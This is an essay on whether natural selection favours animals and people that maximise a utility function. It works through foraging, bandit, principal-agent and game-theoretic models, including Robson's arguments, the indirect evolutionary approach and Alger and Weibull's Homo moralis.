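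In *The behavioural ecology of irrational behaviours*, Huneman and Martens (2017) give a simplified version of the model. An animal chooses among three foods and cannot take another while it is handling one. Food A yields 20 units of energy and takes 20 units of time to handle, food B yields 8 and takes 5, and food C yields 18 and takes 10. After the first unit of time, A and C disappear, whether or not the animal took them, but B remains. A food that is absent at the start never appears later.

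The best first choice depends on how much energy the animal can collect over 20 units of time:

| Foods available | Total if it starts with A | Total if it starts with B | Total if it starts with C | Best first choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 20 | 32 | – | B |
| B and C | – | 32 | 34 | C |
| A and C | 20 | – | 18 | A |
| A, B and C | 20 | 32 | 34 | C |

When B is present, the animal can eat it four times for 32 units, or eat C and then B twice for 34. When only A and C are present, an animal that takes C has nothing to eat for the second half of the period. So the best forager takes B over A, C over B and A over C. Adding B also makes it switch from A to C, which breaks a second rule of consistent choice, the independence of irrelevant alternatives, under which adding an option should not reverse a preference between two others.

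A forager with a fixed ranking of the three foods would do worse. Suppose that offspring are proportional to energy and that the three pairs of foods turn up equally often. The forager that chooses in a circle collects (32 + 34 + 20)/3, or about 28.7 units per choice on average, while the best fixed ranking collects 28. An animal that ranks C first, B second and A last gets 2 units less than the circular chooser whenever it meets A and C, and one that ranks B first, A second and C last gets 2 units less whenever it meets B and C. The ratio of circular choosers to the best foragers with a fixed ranking grows by about 2.4 per cent per generation, so it rises more than tenfold in a hundred generations. If a maximiser is an animal with a utility function over these three foods, then in this model selection eliminates maximisers.

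### Redescribing the options

Huneman and Martens deny that this forager is irrational, and they compare it with a guest in an example by the economist Amartya Sen. A distant acquaintance invites you to tea and you accept. He then adds that you could also have cocaine, and you decide to stay at home. The extra option has reversed your preference between tea and home, which is reasonable because you have learned something about your host. Tea at a house you presume is free of cocaine and tea at a house where people take it are different outcomes.

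In the same way, the presence of B indicates what the forager will be able to eat later. Huneman and Martens therefore replace the three foods with four outcomes, each lasting 20 units of time: C followed by B twice (34 units of energy), B four times (32), A (20), and C followed by nothing (18). The forager always takes the best of these that it can get, so its preferences are consistent. The cycle came from treating two different outcomes as the same food.

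This is surely the better description of what the animal is doing, but it makes the claim of consistency weaker, and one can count by how much. Across the four menus in the table, an animal's first choices can follow 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 patterns. Leaving ties aside, the number of patterns that fit depends on what the utility function ranks:

| What the utility function ranks | Patterns that fit, out of 24 |
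|---|---|
| The three foods | 6 |
| The four longer outcomes | 10 |
| Each food together with the menu it came from | 24 |
| Total energy, with more always better | 1 |

With the four longer outcomes, every pattern of choices between two foods fits some utility function. Even an animal that took A over B, B over C and C over A would count as consistent, although it would get the smaller amount of energy every time. The only remaining constraint is on choices from the full menu. For example, an animal that takes B over A and C over B must take C when all three are present. If the observer also treats a food as a different outcome whenever the menu changes, no pattern is excluded, and the utility function is the trivial one again.

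The last row of the table shows how to recover the lost content. If the observer says beforehand that the forager maximises energy over 20 units of time, 23 of the 24 patterns would refute her claim. This claim is stronger than the original one about the three foods, but its strength comes from a hypothesis about energy, which she could state without the word "utility", as in Charnov's model of patches.

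Redescription can also be justified if it passes a separate test. Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik (2004), in *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice*, point out that a person can rationally prefer lamb to ice cream before dinner, ice cream to coffee just afterwards, and coffee to lamb a few minutes later, because her state changes between the choices. They suspected that differences in state also explained reports of irrational animals, because experimenters have to train animals by feeding them, and different training can leave them more or less hungry.

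In one experiment, starlings chose between a larger meal after a longer delay and a smaller meal after a shorter one. During training the birds also met one of two inferior options, or decoys. A decoy should not affect a consistent bird's choice between the two main meals. But one decoy provided more food than the other over a whole session, so the birds that trained with it were better fed.

The researchers first varied the birds' extra food without using decoys. Birds with less food more strongly preferred the larger meal. The researchers then added the decoys and let food intake differ. Preferences shifted in the same direction, though the result just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.06). With another group, they used extra feeding to equalise intake and found no effect of the decoys. Each decoy group had only six birds, so an effect too small to detect may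 have remained. Still, the claim that the birds' preferences depend on how much they have eaten could have been proved wrong, because the researchers controlled the amount of food themselves and did not infer the birds' hunger from the choices it was supposed to explain.

In the review *Agents and Goals in Evolution, by Samir Okasha*, Jonathan Birch reports that Okasha dismisses many supposed examples of evolved irrationality by giving a better description of the behaviour, but makes an exception for some cases of aggregate risk, which strikes all members of a type at once. In those cases, selection can favour preferences about risk that Okasha thinks no utility function can reconcile with standard theory. This conclusion also depends on the utility function's domain. It holds for functions over ordinary outcomes, such as numbers of offspring, but a function over complete histories would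 fit these animals as easily as any others.

### The tautology problem about fitness

Biologists can stretch claims about fitness too. Rufous hummingbirds choosing between two flowers prefer the one whose nectar varies less, but when choosing among three, they prefer the one with intermediate variation. Their ancestors may have rarely faced three-way choices, or the birds may use a rule that takes little effort and usually works well enough but sometimes fails. Huneman and Martens find such explanations plausible in principle, but they warn that without quantitative models and evidence, anyone can excuse an odd choice as a side effect of something that raises fitness elsewhere.

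An older complaint is that the theory of natural selection is itself empty. Herbert Spencer coined the phrase "survival of the fittest", and Darwin adopted it. If "the fittest" just means those that survive and reproduce the most, then it is true by definition that the fittest survive.

The standard answer, which the philosophers Susan Mills and John Beatty set out in 1979, is that fitness is a propensity, an organism's tendency to leave a certain number of offspring in a given environment. Fragility is similarly a glass's tendency to break when dropped, and a fragile glass may never break. If lightning kills one of two identical twins before it can breed, the other leaves more offspring but was no fitter.

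Robson and Robalino's two types of chooser show why this removes the tautology. The A-choosers are fitter, but if we compare one individual of each type, the B-chooser has a 1/3 chance of leaving two offspring and the A-chooser has a 1/3 chance of leaving only one. The less fit animal therefore leaves more offspring one time in nine. So "the fitter type leaves more offspring" is a prediction that can fail, and it becomes nearly certain only in large populations. A biologist can also estimate fitness in advance, from the warmth of an animal's coat or the success of earlier generations, and then find that she was wrong.

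Part of this answer also applies to utility. If a preference is a propensity to choose, someone who prefers tea to coffee may still pick up the wrong cup, so her utility function is not just a record of what she did. An observer could then excuse every failed prediction as a slip, unless we assume that slips are rarer than choices that match the preference. Under that assumption, an animal that takes A over B, B over C and C over A in most trials of each pair has no consistent ranking of the three.

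The comparison fails because fitness and utility are propensities to do different things. Fitness is a tendency to leave offspring, and people who disagree about much else in biology can agree on how many offspring there are. Huneman and Martens note that behavioural ecologists derive an animal's preferences from the fitness values of its options, whereas economists usually derive the utility function from the preferences. Utility is a tendency to choose certain options, so measuring it requires deciding which options are the same. Two observers of the forager can agree on how many young it has raised, yet disagree about whether it chose the same thing when it took C with B nearby and when it took C alone.

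The propensity answer shows that "selection favours the fitter types" has content, but it gives no reason to think that the fittest type maximises a utility function, which is a separate step of the evolutionary argument. An engineer can examine the structure that makes a glass fragile without breaking it, and a biologist can examine an animal's coat without waiting for its offspring. But an as-if utility function need not correspond to anything inside the animal, so the only way to check it is to watch the animal choose again.

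## Robson's argument that nature would give individuals utility functions

A defender who wants to claim more than that some utility function fits the survivors has to name the function in advance and explain why creatures that have it leave more offspring than creatures that don't. Robson (2001) attempts both in *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?*. His function gives an animal's expected rate of producing offspring at each level of consumption. He argues that an animal with this function can adapt quickly to options whose value it has to discover for itself.

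### The two-armed bandit

Robson's model is a two-armed bandit, a standard problem about learning by trial. A player can pull either of two levers on a slot machine. Each pays out by chance, and the player doesn't know which pays more on average. The player can only find out by trying both, but every pull of the worse lever is a loss compared with pulling the better one.

In Robson's version, an animal chooses between two sources of food many times over its life. Each choice gives it a rate of consumption, which varies by chance in a way the animal does not know beforehand. Each rate of consumption produces offspring at a certain rate. Robson calls the function that links consumption to offspring a biological utility function.

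The animal follows a rule of thumb, which Vromen describes as follows:

1. It tries the two sources in turn.
2. It keeps a running difference, adding the utility of whatever the first source provides and subtracting the utility of whatever the second provides.
3. When the difference passes a critical value in either direction, the trial phase ends.
4. From then on, the animal always chooses the source that is ahead.

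Suppose a forager can pick berries on a hillside, which yields 4 every day, or in a marsh, which yields 10 on half of all days and none on the rest. Over a thousand days, a forager would leave 6 offspring if it ate 4 berries every day, 8 if it ate 10, and none if it ate none. The utilities of 4, 10 and 0 berries are therefore 6, 8 and 0. The marsh provides more berries on average, 5 a day against 4, but its average utility is (8 + 0)/2 = 4, against 6 on the hillside.

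Each round, made up of one day in each place, raises the running difference by 6 if the marsh is bare and lowers it by 2 if the marsh is full, so the difference rises by 2 per round on average. If the forager commits when the difference reaches 20 in either direction, the trial phase lasts ten to twelve rounds on average, and the forager settles in the marsh by mistake about 0.2 per cent of the time. Committing at 10 instead would roughly halve the trial phase but raise the chance of a mistake to nearly 5 per cent. This trade-off hardly matters in a long life, because even a trial phase long enough to make mistakes very rare takes up only a small part of that life.

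Robson proves two results. The sufficiency result is that an animal with the biological utility function and this rule maximises its expected offspring, whatever the two distributions are, provided it makes enough choices. The necessity result is that any rule that is optimal for every pair of distributions must have this same utility function implicit in its choices.

The forager in the sufficiency result adds, subtracts and compares, without having beliefs about probabilities or calculating an expected utility. Over many rounds, the running difference comes to reflect the difference between the two averages.

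### Vromen's objections

Vromen objects that the sufficiency result assumes the utility function instead of explaining it, because the forager already has the function when the model begins. The complaint is only partly fair. Any explanation by natural selection compares individuals that have a trait with individuals that lack it, so Robson is entitled to include some foragers with the function. But the comparison can show only that the function is an advantage, not how the first forager came to have it.

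Vromen also argues that the rule is less simple than it looks. It needs little computation, but the forager has to remember an exact figure throughout a possibly long trial phase, despite distractions. He doubts that even modern humans would manage this without mistakes. For ancestors with weaker minds, he suggests a rule that requires no recall, which is to choose the same source again if the last experience was satisfying enough and otherwise switch.

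Suppose a forager with this no-recall rule demands a utility of at least 7. It leaves the hillside after every visit, because the utility of 6 there is too low, and stays in the marsh after every good day there. It therefore spends two days in the marsh for each day on the hillside, and its average utility is (6 + 4 + 4)/3, or about 4.7. If it chose between the two places by tossing a coin each morning, it would average 5. If it demanded only 5, it would stay on the hillside permanently, even if the marsh began to yield 10 berries every day.

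The no-recall forager and Robson's forager have the same utility function, yet only Robson's reliably succeeds. Vromen concludes that Robson has explained why sophisticated cognitive powers evolved, but not why utility did. However, the utility function matters too. With the same memory, a forager that followed Robson's rule perfectly but counted berries instead of offspring would usually settle in the marsh, where it would leave a third fewer offspring. Its failure helps to explain why utility should reflect offspring. It doesn't help Robson explain why a forager should have a utility function at all, because the berry-counter has one too.

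Some evidence suggests that small brains can cope with bandit problems. Robson reports a 1978 experiment in which John Krebs, Alex Kacelnik and Peter Taylor gave great tits two options with unknown chances of success. The birds gave up some immediate reward to learn, and came within 5 per cent of the theoretical maximum payoff. This counts against Vromen's worry about memory, although the birds may have used some other rule. The experiment doesn't test the utility function, because each trial ended in either success or failure, and any scale that puts success above failure ranks the two options in the same order.

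The model can explain why foragers have utility functions at all only if it includes rivals that lack them. Robson's automata do badly almost by construction, because their genes have had no chance to adapt to this particular hillside and marsh, so their choice between the two is only a guess. The rivals do not include Vromen's creature with many specialised mechanisms. Vromen also doubts that human ancestors ever faced a problem much like the bandit. Robson offers the bandit as a model of novelty, but no new option ever appears in it.

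### What every optimal rule has in common

Robson's necessity result avoids the charge of circularity because it covers every possible rule an animal might follow and does not assume that the animal has a utility function or any preferences. The animal might keep a running difference, go by smell or rely on a complicated set of reflexes.

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem helps to explain why the result holds. If a rule is optimal whatever the two distributions are, an animal that follows it over a long life must nearly always choose the source with the higher expected offspring. An observer who watched such animals face many different pairs of sources could therefore work out that the rule ranks distributions of food by expected offspring. Apart from the choice of zero and unit, the biological utility function is the only one whose averages always give that ranking. An animal whose choices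 fitted some other function, such as the number of berries, would choose the source with lower expected offspring in some pair, as the berry-counter does with the hillside and the marsh.

The animal's choices could contradict this utility function, unlike the trivial one that fits any behaviour. A biologist could measure how food affects fertility, write down the function, and predict which of two food sources the animal will choose, even if she has never seen it face that choice. If it repeatedly settled on the source with fewer expected offspring, she would have to conclude that it was not maximising this function.

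However, the result shows only that the animal behaves as if it maximised utility. In Robson's words, the utility function must be implicit "in a revealed preference sense", meaning that an observer can infer it from the animal's choices.

The words "for all distributions" also matter, because selection can only remove mistakes that animals get the chance to make. If the hillside and the marsh were the only sources on an island, a forager could score each day as 1 if it ate and 0 if it didn't. The hillside would average 1 and the marsh 1/2, so this forager would settle on the hillside as reliably as one with the biological utility function. Its scale is wrong, since it treats 10 berries as no better than 4, but selection would not correct the error. The more varied the sources a population meets, the closer its implicit utility function has to be to the biological one. The result also depends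 on expected offspring being the right measure of fitness, and Robson and Robalino explain that it may not be when many individuals share the same luck.

In the sufficiency result, Robson assumes that the forager has substantive utility. In the necessity result, he derives the utility function, but it only describes behaviour. Neither result therefore shows that selection would produce a creature with substantive utility where there was none before.

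### Evolution as principal, individual as agent

Robson and Robalino restate the case using the principal-agent model, which economists apply to the owner of a firm (the principal) and her manager (the agent). He knows more than she does about the firm's daily business, so she leaves decisions to him and designs a contract that gives him a reason to care about her profits. Robson and Robalino cast evolution as the principal and the individual as the agent. Selection has had many generations to shape tastes according to which diets left more offspring, so the individual's tastes carry information about the long-run value of foods. The individual, in turn, knows where those foods are at the moment.

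In their model, an individual divides her time among several foods and chooses a location at which to look for each. If she spends a share πᵢ of her time on food i, and her chance of finding a unit in each period at the chosen location is pᵢ, then she obtains that food at the rate πᵢpᵢ. A function λ turns her whole diet into a rate of producing offspring:

offspring rate = λ(π₁p₁, π₂p₂, …)

If the chances of finding food stay the same for long enough, selection can directly fix the best locations and division of time, so the individual has nothing to decide. If the chances change too quickly for that, but she can observe them, Robson and Robalino propose that nature builds λ into her as a utility function and leaves the choices to her.

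Suppose there are two foods, fish and roots, and λ multiplies the two rates, so a diet of only one food is worthless. The best plan is to spend half the time on each. Roots are always on the hill, where the chance of finding them is 0.5. The chance of catching a fish used to be 0.6 at the lake and 0.2 at the river, but this year it is 0.1 at the lake and 0.4 at the river. An automaton that still fishes at the lake gets an offspring rate of (0.5 × 0.1) × (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.0125. An individual who maximises λ moves to the river and gets (0.5 × 0.4) × (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.05, which is four times as much.

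The argument depends on one sentence by Robson and Robalino. Having built λ into the individuals, they add that these "should be given the motivation to maximize this utility function". This is a recommendation to a designer. An individual with λ and this motivation would do as well as possible, but the model does not show how selection would supply the motivation, or that nothing else would do as well. In the fish-and-roots example, an individual would do as well with two habits, spending equal time on each food and looking for each where it is most plentiful. With a different λ, the best division of time could depend on the chances of finding each food, and the habit of equal time would then lead to fewer offspring. An argument for maximisation has to show that the environment changes in ways that no such set of habits can handle.

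Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, are more explicit about this. They describe their principal-agent model as a metaphor for the outcome of an evolutionary process that they do not model. They compare several designs that would lead to the same actions. An individual could be born with all the information that selection has accumulated and care only about offspring. Or she could have a utility function that assigns 1 to the best action in each situation and 0 to the rest, which Rayo and Robson say would make her an automaton. This is the trivial utility function again, with the best policy in place of an arbitrary one. Or she could have a utility function shaped by selection under past conditions, and maximise its expected value using what she knows about present ones.

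Rayo and Robson choose the last design because it best matches human beings, who are born without knowledge of nutrition and draw inferences from what they see. They allow that we may have this design by historical accident. They therefore take maximisation from observation of people rather than deriving it from selection. If all the designs lead to the same actions, they also lead to the same number of offspring, so selection in the model does not favour any of them. To choose between them, Rayo and Robson offer what they call a speculative argument, that an animal with an immense list of instructions would be less efficient than one that works out what to do.

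### The cost of storing instincts

Robson had already put a similar argument into numbers. Suppose an animal may meet any two of N foods and has to take the better one. It could store a separate instruction for each pair, which takes N(N − 1)/2 instructions, or store one utility for each food and compare the two it meets. Ten foods need 45 instructions or 10 utilities, and a hundred foods need 4,950 instructions or 100 utilities. In a later version that Vromen quotes, Robson also counts the resources needed for the ability to compare, which don't depend on the number of foods. If that ability took as many resources as a thousand instructions, and a utility took as many as one instruction, using utilities would take fewer resources from 47 foods upwards.

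This argument could support more than the claim that animals behave as if they maximise utility. The two animals make identical choices, so if selection favours the one with utilities, it does so because of how that animal's brain stores the information. The premises concern the resources that storage requires and do not mention maximisation, so they don't beg the question, though they do assume that the foods have a fixed order of fitness.

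Vromen replies that Robson has no reason to suppose that instincts require a separate instruction for each pair of foods. That is true, but the obvious way to shorten the list would be to store the foods in order from best to worst, and a stored order that guides choice is already a simple utility function. Vromen's stronger reply is that Robson counts the resources needed for the ability to compare utilities only once, but using that ability takes effort at every meal, whereas using an instinct may take almost none. Which animal's brain needs fewer resources depends on this repeated effort, and Vromen points out that nobody could calculate it from what Robson provides.

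### Preference, instinct and trial

Robson and Robalino also compare a built-in preference with learning from experience. They return to option A, which yields two offspring with probability 2/3 and otherwise one, and option B, which yields two with probability 1/3 and otherwise one. The averages are 5/3 and 4/3. One type has a built-in preference for A, but this time its rival starts with no preference. Members of the rival type try each option once, then commit to whichever gave more offspring, tossing a coin if there was a tie.

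A sampler sees two offspring from A and one from B with probability 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9. The two options tie with probability 4/9 as well, and the coin then chooses A half the time. A sampler therefore commits to A with probability 4/9 + 2/9 = 2/3, and to B with probability 1/3. Leaving aside any offspring from the trials, samplers average

2/3 × 5/3 + 1/3 × 4/3 = 14/9

or about 1.56, against 1.67 for those who prefer A. The ratio of A-lovers to samplers grows by a factor of 15/14 per generation, so it doubles in about ten generations.

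This is a victory for inherited information and not yet for utility, because taking A by instinct works just as well as preferring it. If conditions vary, the instinct and the preference also fail together. Suppose that for a random half of the individuals in each generation, local conditions swap the two options' probabilities, so that B is the better choice:

| Type | Average offspring if A is better for everyone | Average offspring if A is better for half |
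|---|---|---|
| Prefers A | 5/3 ≈ 1.67 | 3/2 = 1.50 |
| Takes A by instinct | 5/3 ≈ 1.67 | 3/2 = 1.50 |
| Tries each option once | 14/9 ≈ 1.56 | 14/9 ≈ 1.56 |

Samplers now do best because they treat the two options alike, so the swap doesn't affect them. They do better than the others once A is the worse choice for more than a third of individuals.

The best type in changing conditions would inherit what stays the same and learn what varies. Robson's forager inherits a value for each amount of food, fixed by its ancestors' experience, and learns for itself which source provides the food. The argument for utility therefore depends on the link from food to offspring being stable while the link from action to food keeps changing. If both links were stable, an instinct would do just as well, and if both changed, an inherited taste for food could mislead the forager.

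### Why food and status matter as well as offspring

Robson argues that people care about things other than offspring, even though selection acts on offspring, because an individual produces too few offspring to learn from. Someone could otherwise care only about offspring and treat food as a means to having them. The samplers go wrong a third of the time because they judge each option by a single birth, whereas an animal that judges its options by food gets evidence every day. Robson compares utility to the scores in the chess program Deep Blue, which could look only a limited number of moves ahead and so had to assign values to pieces and positions as well as to winning.

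Samuelson and Swinkels, in *Information, evolution and utility*, add that a taste for food can correct for mistaken beliefs. In their model, an individual can accept or reject an option, such as eating a steak. He survives long enough to reproduce with probability p if he eats and q if he doesn't. He sees only imperfect signals of these probabilities, from which he forms an estimate d of p − q. If surviving to reproduce has a utility of 1 and eating itself has a utility of y, he eats whenever y + d is positive.

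If he interprets his signals correctly, the best value of y is 0: he should care only about success, and a taste for steak would worsen his choices. But suppose that whenever he estimates the difference at d, the true difference is on average 0.1 + 0.5d. Eating then improves his chances whenever d is above −0.2, so the best value of y is 0.2. For example, when he believes that the steak will lower his chance of success by 10 percentage points, it will on average raise it by 5, and his taste for steak makes him eat it despite his belief.

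The less his estimates reveal about the truth, the stronger the urge has to be. If the true difference were 0.1 + 0.1d, the best value of y would be 1, enough to override almost any belief. Samuelson and Swinkels give the example of blinking, which people can put off for only a few seconds, presumably because they rarely have good evidence that they should put it off. By contrast, an act needs no utility of its own if the individual understands where it leads. For example, someone who likes sex and knows that courtship leads to it doesn't need to enjoy courtship.

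Selection could in principle correct the beliefs instead of adding a taste. Samuelson and Swinkels think this is much harder, because a mutation can easily make an animal like carrots a little more, but building in knowledge of vitamin A and its effects would take a great many changes. Their model does not explain why anyone has a utility function, though, because every individual in it maximises expected utility from the start, and mutations change only the utilities of success and of eating.

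Rayo and Robson reach a similar conclusion without supposing that individuals misread their evidence. The individual simply lacks some of the information that selection has built into her tastes. Suppose she has to decide how far to stay from a bear, and that her fitness falls with the square of the gap between the distance x that she chooses and the best distance D, which she does not know. Her own evidence suggests 20 metres. Over many generations the best distance has tended to be 100 metres, and this inherited information is three times as precise as her own. The best choice is the weighted average, 3/4 × 100 + 1/4 × 20 = 80 metres. If she cared only about fitness and used only her own evidence, she would choose 20. But she will choose 80 if her utility function is

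U = −(x − D)² − 3(x − 100)²

Rayo and Robson give the example of a hiker on Baffin Island who worries more about polar bears than about river crossings, although the rivers are the greater danger overall. The first term in the hiker's utility function is fitness, and the second is, in effect, a built-in fear of bears. There is hardly ever a good reason to approach a bear, but often good reasons to cross a river, so it makes sense for the hiker's own judgement to count for more at the river.

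Rayo and Robson extend the model to status by adding a neighbour who has her own evidence about the same conditions. The individual cannot see this evidence but can see what the neighbour does, so her best choice moves part of the way towards the neighbour's. A utility function that penalises any difference between the two choices will produce this behaviour, which they call "keeping up with the Jones's". They connect it with experiments in which monkeys readily learned to fear snakes by watching a frightened monkey, but were much harder to teach to fear flowers. In the model, people give more weight to a neighbour's choice where inherited information is more precise, as it presumably is about snakes.

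This accounts for a wish to do as others do, but a concern with status usually also includes a wish to have more than they have. In Rayo and Robson's example, the individual loses as much utility by exceeding her neighbour as by falling short by the same amount. In his 2001 survey of the biological basis of economic behaviour, Robson found it eminently plausible that a concern with status had a biological origin, but thought nobody had yet given a definitive account of it.

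## Contests between preferences

A concern for status is a preference about other people, so whether it helps someone depends partly on how those people respond. Economists study such preferences with the indirect evolutionary approach, which Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari introduced in 1992. Alger, in *Evolutionarily stable preferences* (2023), surveys these models, which usually work as follows:

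1. Each individual inherits a utility function, which need not match fitness.
2. Individuals meet in pairs and play a game.
3. Each takes the action that gives her the most utility, given what the other does. If neither could gain utility by switching, their choices form a Nash equilibrium.
4. The choices determine how many offspring each player has, and the offspring inherit their parent's utility function.

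Selection affects preferences only through the actions they lead to, which is why economists call the approach indirect. Everyone in such a model maximises some utility function from the start, and selection determines which of these functions spread.

### A trust game

A lender decides whether to trust a borrower with a loan. If she doesn't, both get 1 unit of fitness. If she lends and he repays, both get 2. If she lends and he keeps the money, he gets 3 and she gets 0.

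Suppose that lenders care only about their own fitness. Some borrowers do too, and they would keep the money because cheating gives them 3 units of fitness and repaying gives them 2. Other borrowers would feel guilty, which lowers the utility of cheating by 2 but doesn't change its effect on fitness. For them, cheating has a utility of 3 − 2 = 1 and repaying has a utility of 2, so they repay.

If lenders can tell honest borrowers from cheats, they lend only to the honest ones, so honest borrowers get 2 and cheats get 1. If these payoffs are numbers of offspring, the ratio of honest borrowers to cheats doubles every generation, and honest borrowers who start as one in a thousand become the majority after ten generations. Guilt would stop honest borrowers from taking the payoff of 3 for cheating on a loan, but cheats can't get it either, because nobody lends to them.

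The contest could also include a borrower who has no preferences and repays by reflex. Lenders can see this too, so they would lend to him and he would also get 2. The contest therefore selects for repayment, not for maximising as such.

The reflex can even do better than guilt. Suppose that cheating sometimes pays 5. The guilt-prone borrower would then cheat, since 5 − 2 is more than 2. Lenders foresee this and refuse him, so he gets 1 while the reflexive borrower still gets 2. Now suppose that repaying sometimes leaves the borrower with only 0.5. The reflexive borrower repays and ends up with 0.5. The guilt-prone borrower would cheat, so he gets no loan and keeps his 1. In this example, the guilt-prone maximiser does better overall only if ruinous loans are more than twice as common as tempting ones.

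The result changes if lenders cannot tell borrowers apart. A lender who knows only that a share h of borrowers are honest expects 2h from lending and 1 from not lending, so she lends if h is more than half. While lenders lend, honest borrowers get 2 and cheats get 3. If 90 per cent of borrowers are honest at first, only about 44 per cent are honest six generations later, and lending stops. Every borrower then gets 1, and selection no longer favours either type. But if lenders still make a loan by mistake one time in ten, honest borrowers average 1.1 and cheats 1.2, so the share of honest borrowers keeps falling. A borrower who keeps the money by reflex does as well as one who keeps it after weighing his options.

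People's ability to recognise a cheat could also evolve, so in *Co-evolution of Preferences and Information in Simple Games of Trust*, Güth, Kliemt and Peleg treat preferences and information as evolving together.

### When others can see what you want

Visible preferences can also reward spite. In an example of Alger's, two people fish in the same lake. If one puts in effort x and the other puts in effort y, the fitness of the one who puts in x is

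w(x, y) = (10 − y/2)x − x²

Each person's effort lowers the other's return because it leaves fewer fish. Two people who maximise their own fitness each put in an effort of 4 and get a fitness of 16. Suppose a mutant appears whose utility is her own fitness minus half of the other person's. She puts in 4.52, and a fitness maximiser who can see her preference cuts back to 3.87. The mutant gets 16.02, slightly more than the 16 that fitness maximisers get when paired with each other, so her spiteful preference spreads while it is rare.

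Two spiteful people who play each other get only 14.8 each, which stops this degree of spite from spreading beyond about 13 per cent of the population. Among utility functions that add a fixed multiple of the other person's fitness to one's own, the only stable multiple in this game is −1/5. Everyone then puts in about 4.17 and gets 15.6, which is less than they would get if they all maximised their fitness. Alger shows that in games where each person's effort makes the other's more productive, as in a team, the stable multiple is positive, so selection favours some altruism.

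Spite benefits the mutant because it commits her to fishing hard, but a reflex would commit her just as well. A fisher who always put in 4.29 units of effort, and whom others could recognise as doing so, would get a payoff of 16.07 against fitness maximisers, a little more than the spiteful mutant gets.

### Homo moralis

This advantage disappears when preferences are hidden, so *Homo economicus* can survive in a large population where people meet at random. In *Homo Moralis*, Alger and Weibull (2012) kept preferences hidden but dropped the assumption of random meeting.

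Let r be the probability that someone with a very rare preference meets another person who has it. When people meet at random, r is 0. For brothers and sisters who each copy one parent at random, it is 1/2: a girl with a rare preference got it from one parent, and her brother had an even chance of copying the same one. Alger and Weibull's result is that selection favours the utility function

u(x, y) = (1 − κ)·w(x, y) + κ·w(x, x), with κ = r

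In this formula, w(x, y) is a person's actual fitness when she does x and her partner does y, and w(x, x) is what her fitness would be if her partner also did x. Alger and Weibull call someone with this function *Homo moralis*, because w(x, x) expresses her Kantian concern. They call κ (kappa) her degree of morality, and if it is 0, she is *Homo economicus*.

For the main step of the proof, suppose the population does x and a few newcomers do z. The newcomers meet each other with probability r, so their average fitness is (1 − r)·w(z, x) + r·w(z, z). *Homo moralis* maximises this same quantity when κ equals r. So if the residents are *Homo moralis* with that κ, a newcomer can do no better than choose x, and one who chooses anything worse has fewer offspring.

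If siblings fish together, for example, r is 1/2 and *Homo moralis* puts in 3.64. Two siblings of this type get 16.53 each. Newcomers who put in 4 would get 16.73 when they fished with *Homo moralis* and 16 when they fished with each other. Their average of 16.36 is less than 16.53, so they would die out. In a population that puts in 4, newcomers who put in 3.64 would average 16.20 against the residents' 16, so they would spread.

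The result depends on r being fixed by how people meet. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023) lets preferences influence both whom people pair up with and what they do. In that model, selfish preferences and preferences for efficient outcomes can each fail to prevail.

*Homo moralis* maximises a utility function over strategies, but if she can randomise, she need not maximise expected utility. Suppose that two players get 5 each if both cooperate and 3 each if both defect, and that if only one defects, the defector gets 7 and the cooperator 2. Suppose also that κ is 1/2 and that the partner cooperates with probability 2/3. *Homo moralis* then gets a utility of 4.50 from cooperating for certain, 4.33 from defecting for certain, and 4.56 from cooperating with probability 2/3. She therefore prefers a gamble between the two actions to either action alone. An expected-utility maximiser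 could not, because an average of two numbers cannot be higher than both of them. Alger and Weibull point out that these preferences generally break the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Their model could therefore count against expected utility, as Vromen wanted from such models, but not against maximisation.

Alger and Weibull also include hard-wired behaviour indirectly. To prove that other types are vulnerable, they assume that for every strategy z there is someone committed to it, for instance with the utility function −(x − z)², where x is her own strategy. She plays z whatever her partner does, so she is an automaton described as a maximiser. If z is what *Homo moralis* would play, she also has as many offspring as *Homo moralis*. When only committed types compete, they find that selection leads to the same behaviour as before, provided that *Homo moralis* always has a single best reply.

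Alger argues that preferences and fixed strategies still differ in an important way, because preferences can guide people in unfamiliar situations. This is a good reason to expect preferences to evolve. But in these models each generation plays the same game as the one before, so this advantage never appears.

### Koliofotis's criticism

Koliofotis (2020) says in *Applying evolutionary methods in economics* that the economists who build these models have not argued that utility maximisers had an advantage over creatures that follow simple heuristics. The economists compare utility functions only with one another, and study what people want "given that people are rational". Koliofotis thinks that whether maximisers or heuristic followers would have had the advantage depends on how stable the environments of human ancestors were. He would make the same complaint about modellers who assumed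 that everyone used heuristics.

He suggests settling the matter with evidence from other primates, from hunter-gatherers, and from the order of changes in the social lives of human ancestors. He finds that economists who use the indirect approach have made no serious attempt to collect this evidence.

Koliofotis nonetheless prefers these models to ones that deal only with behaviour. Suppose a biologist shows that selection favoured tit-for-tat, the strategy of cooperating at first and then copying the partner's last move. People might play tit-for-tat out of selfishness, altruism or a liking for fairness, so her result doesn't reveal what they want. A modeller who wants to explain preferences has to assume something about how minds work.

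A defender can reply that these models assume rationality and were never meant to explain it. Alger and Weibull begin their paper by asking which preferences will prevail "in a society of rational individuals". Explaining why one species of clover outgrows another doesn't require explaining why plants photosynthesise. This defence works for the question Alger and Weibull ask. The reasoning becomes circular only if someone cites their result as evidence that selection made people rational.

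Economists still use the approach this way. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) adds AI systems to a model where people meet at random and hide their preferences. The paper also starts with individuals who already have preferences and act on them.

### Contests without utility functions

Lehmann, Alger and Weibull (2015), in *Does evolution lead to maximizing behavior?*, start with a population whose members need not have utility functions. They live in small groups on separate patches of land. Their offspring either stay or move to another patch, and compete for the places of adults that have died. Each individual has a type, which is a rule that determines what it does in each internal state and how experience changes that state. The rule could be a reflex or an elaborate calculation.

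A type is uninvadable if the line of any single mutant that appears among its members is certain to die out. Lehmann and colleagues look for a goal function such that individuals who maximised it would settle on exactly the uninvadable strategies. If there is one, an observer could describe the survivors as maximisers, even though the model did not assume that individuals maximise anything.

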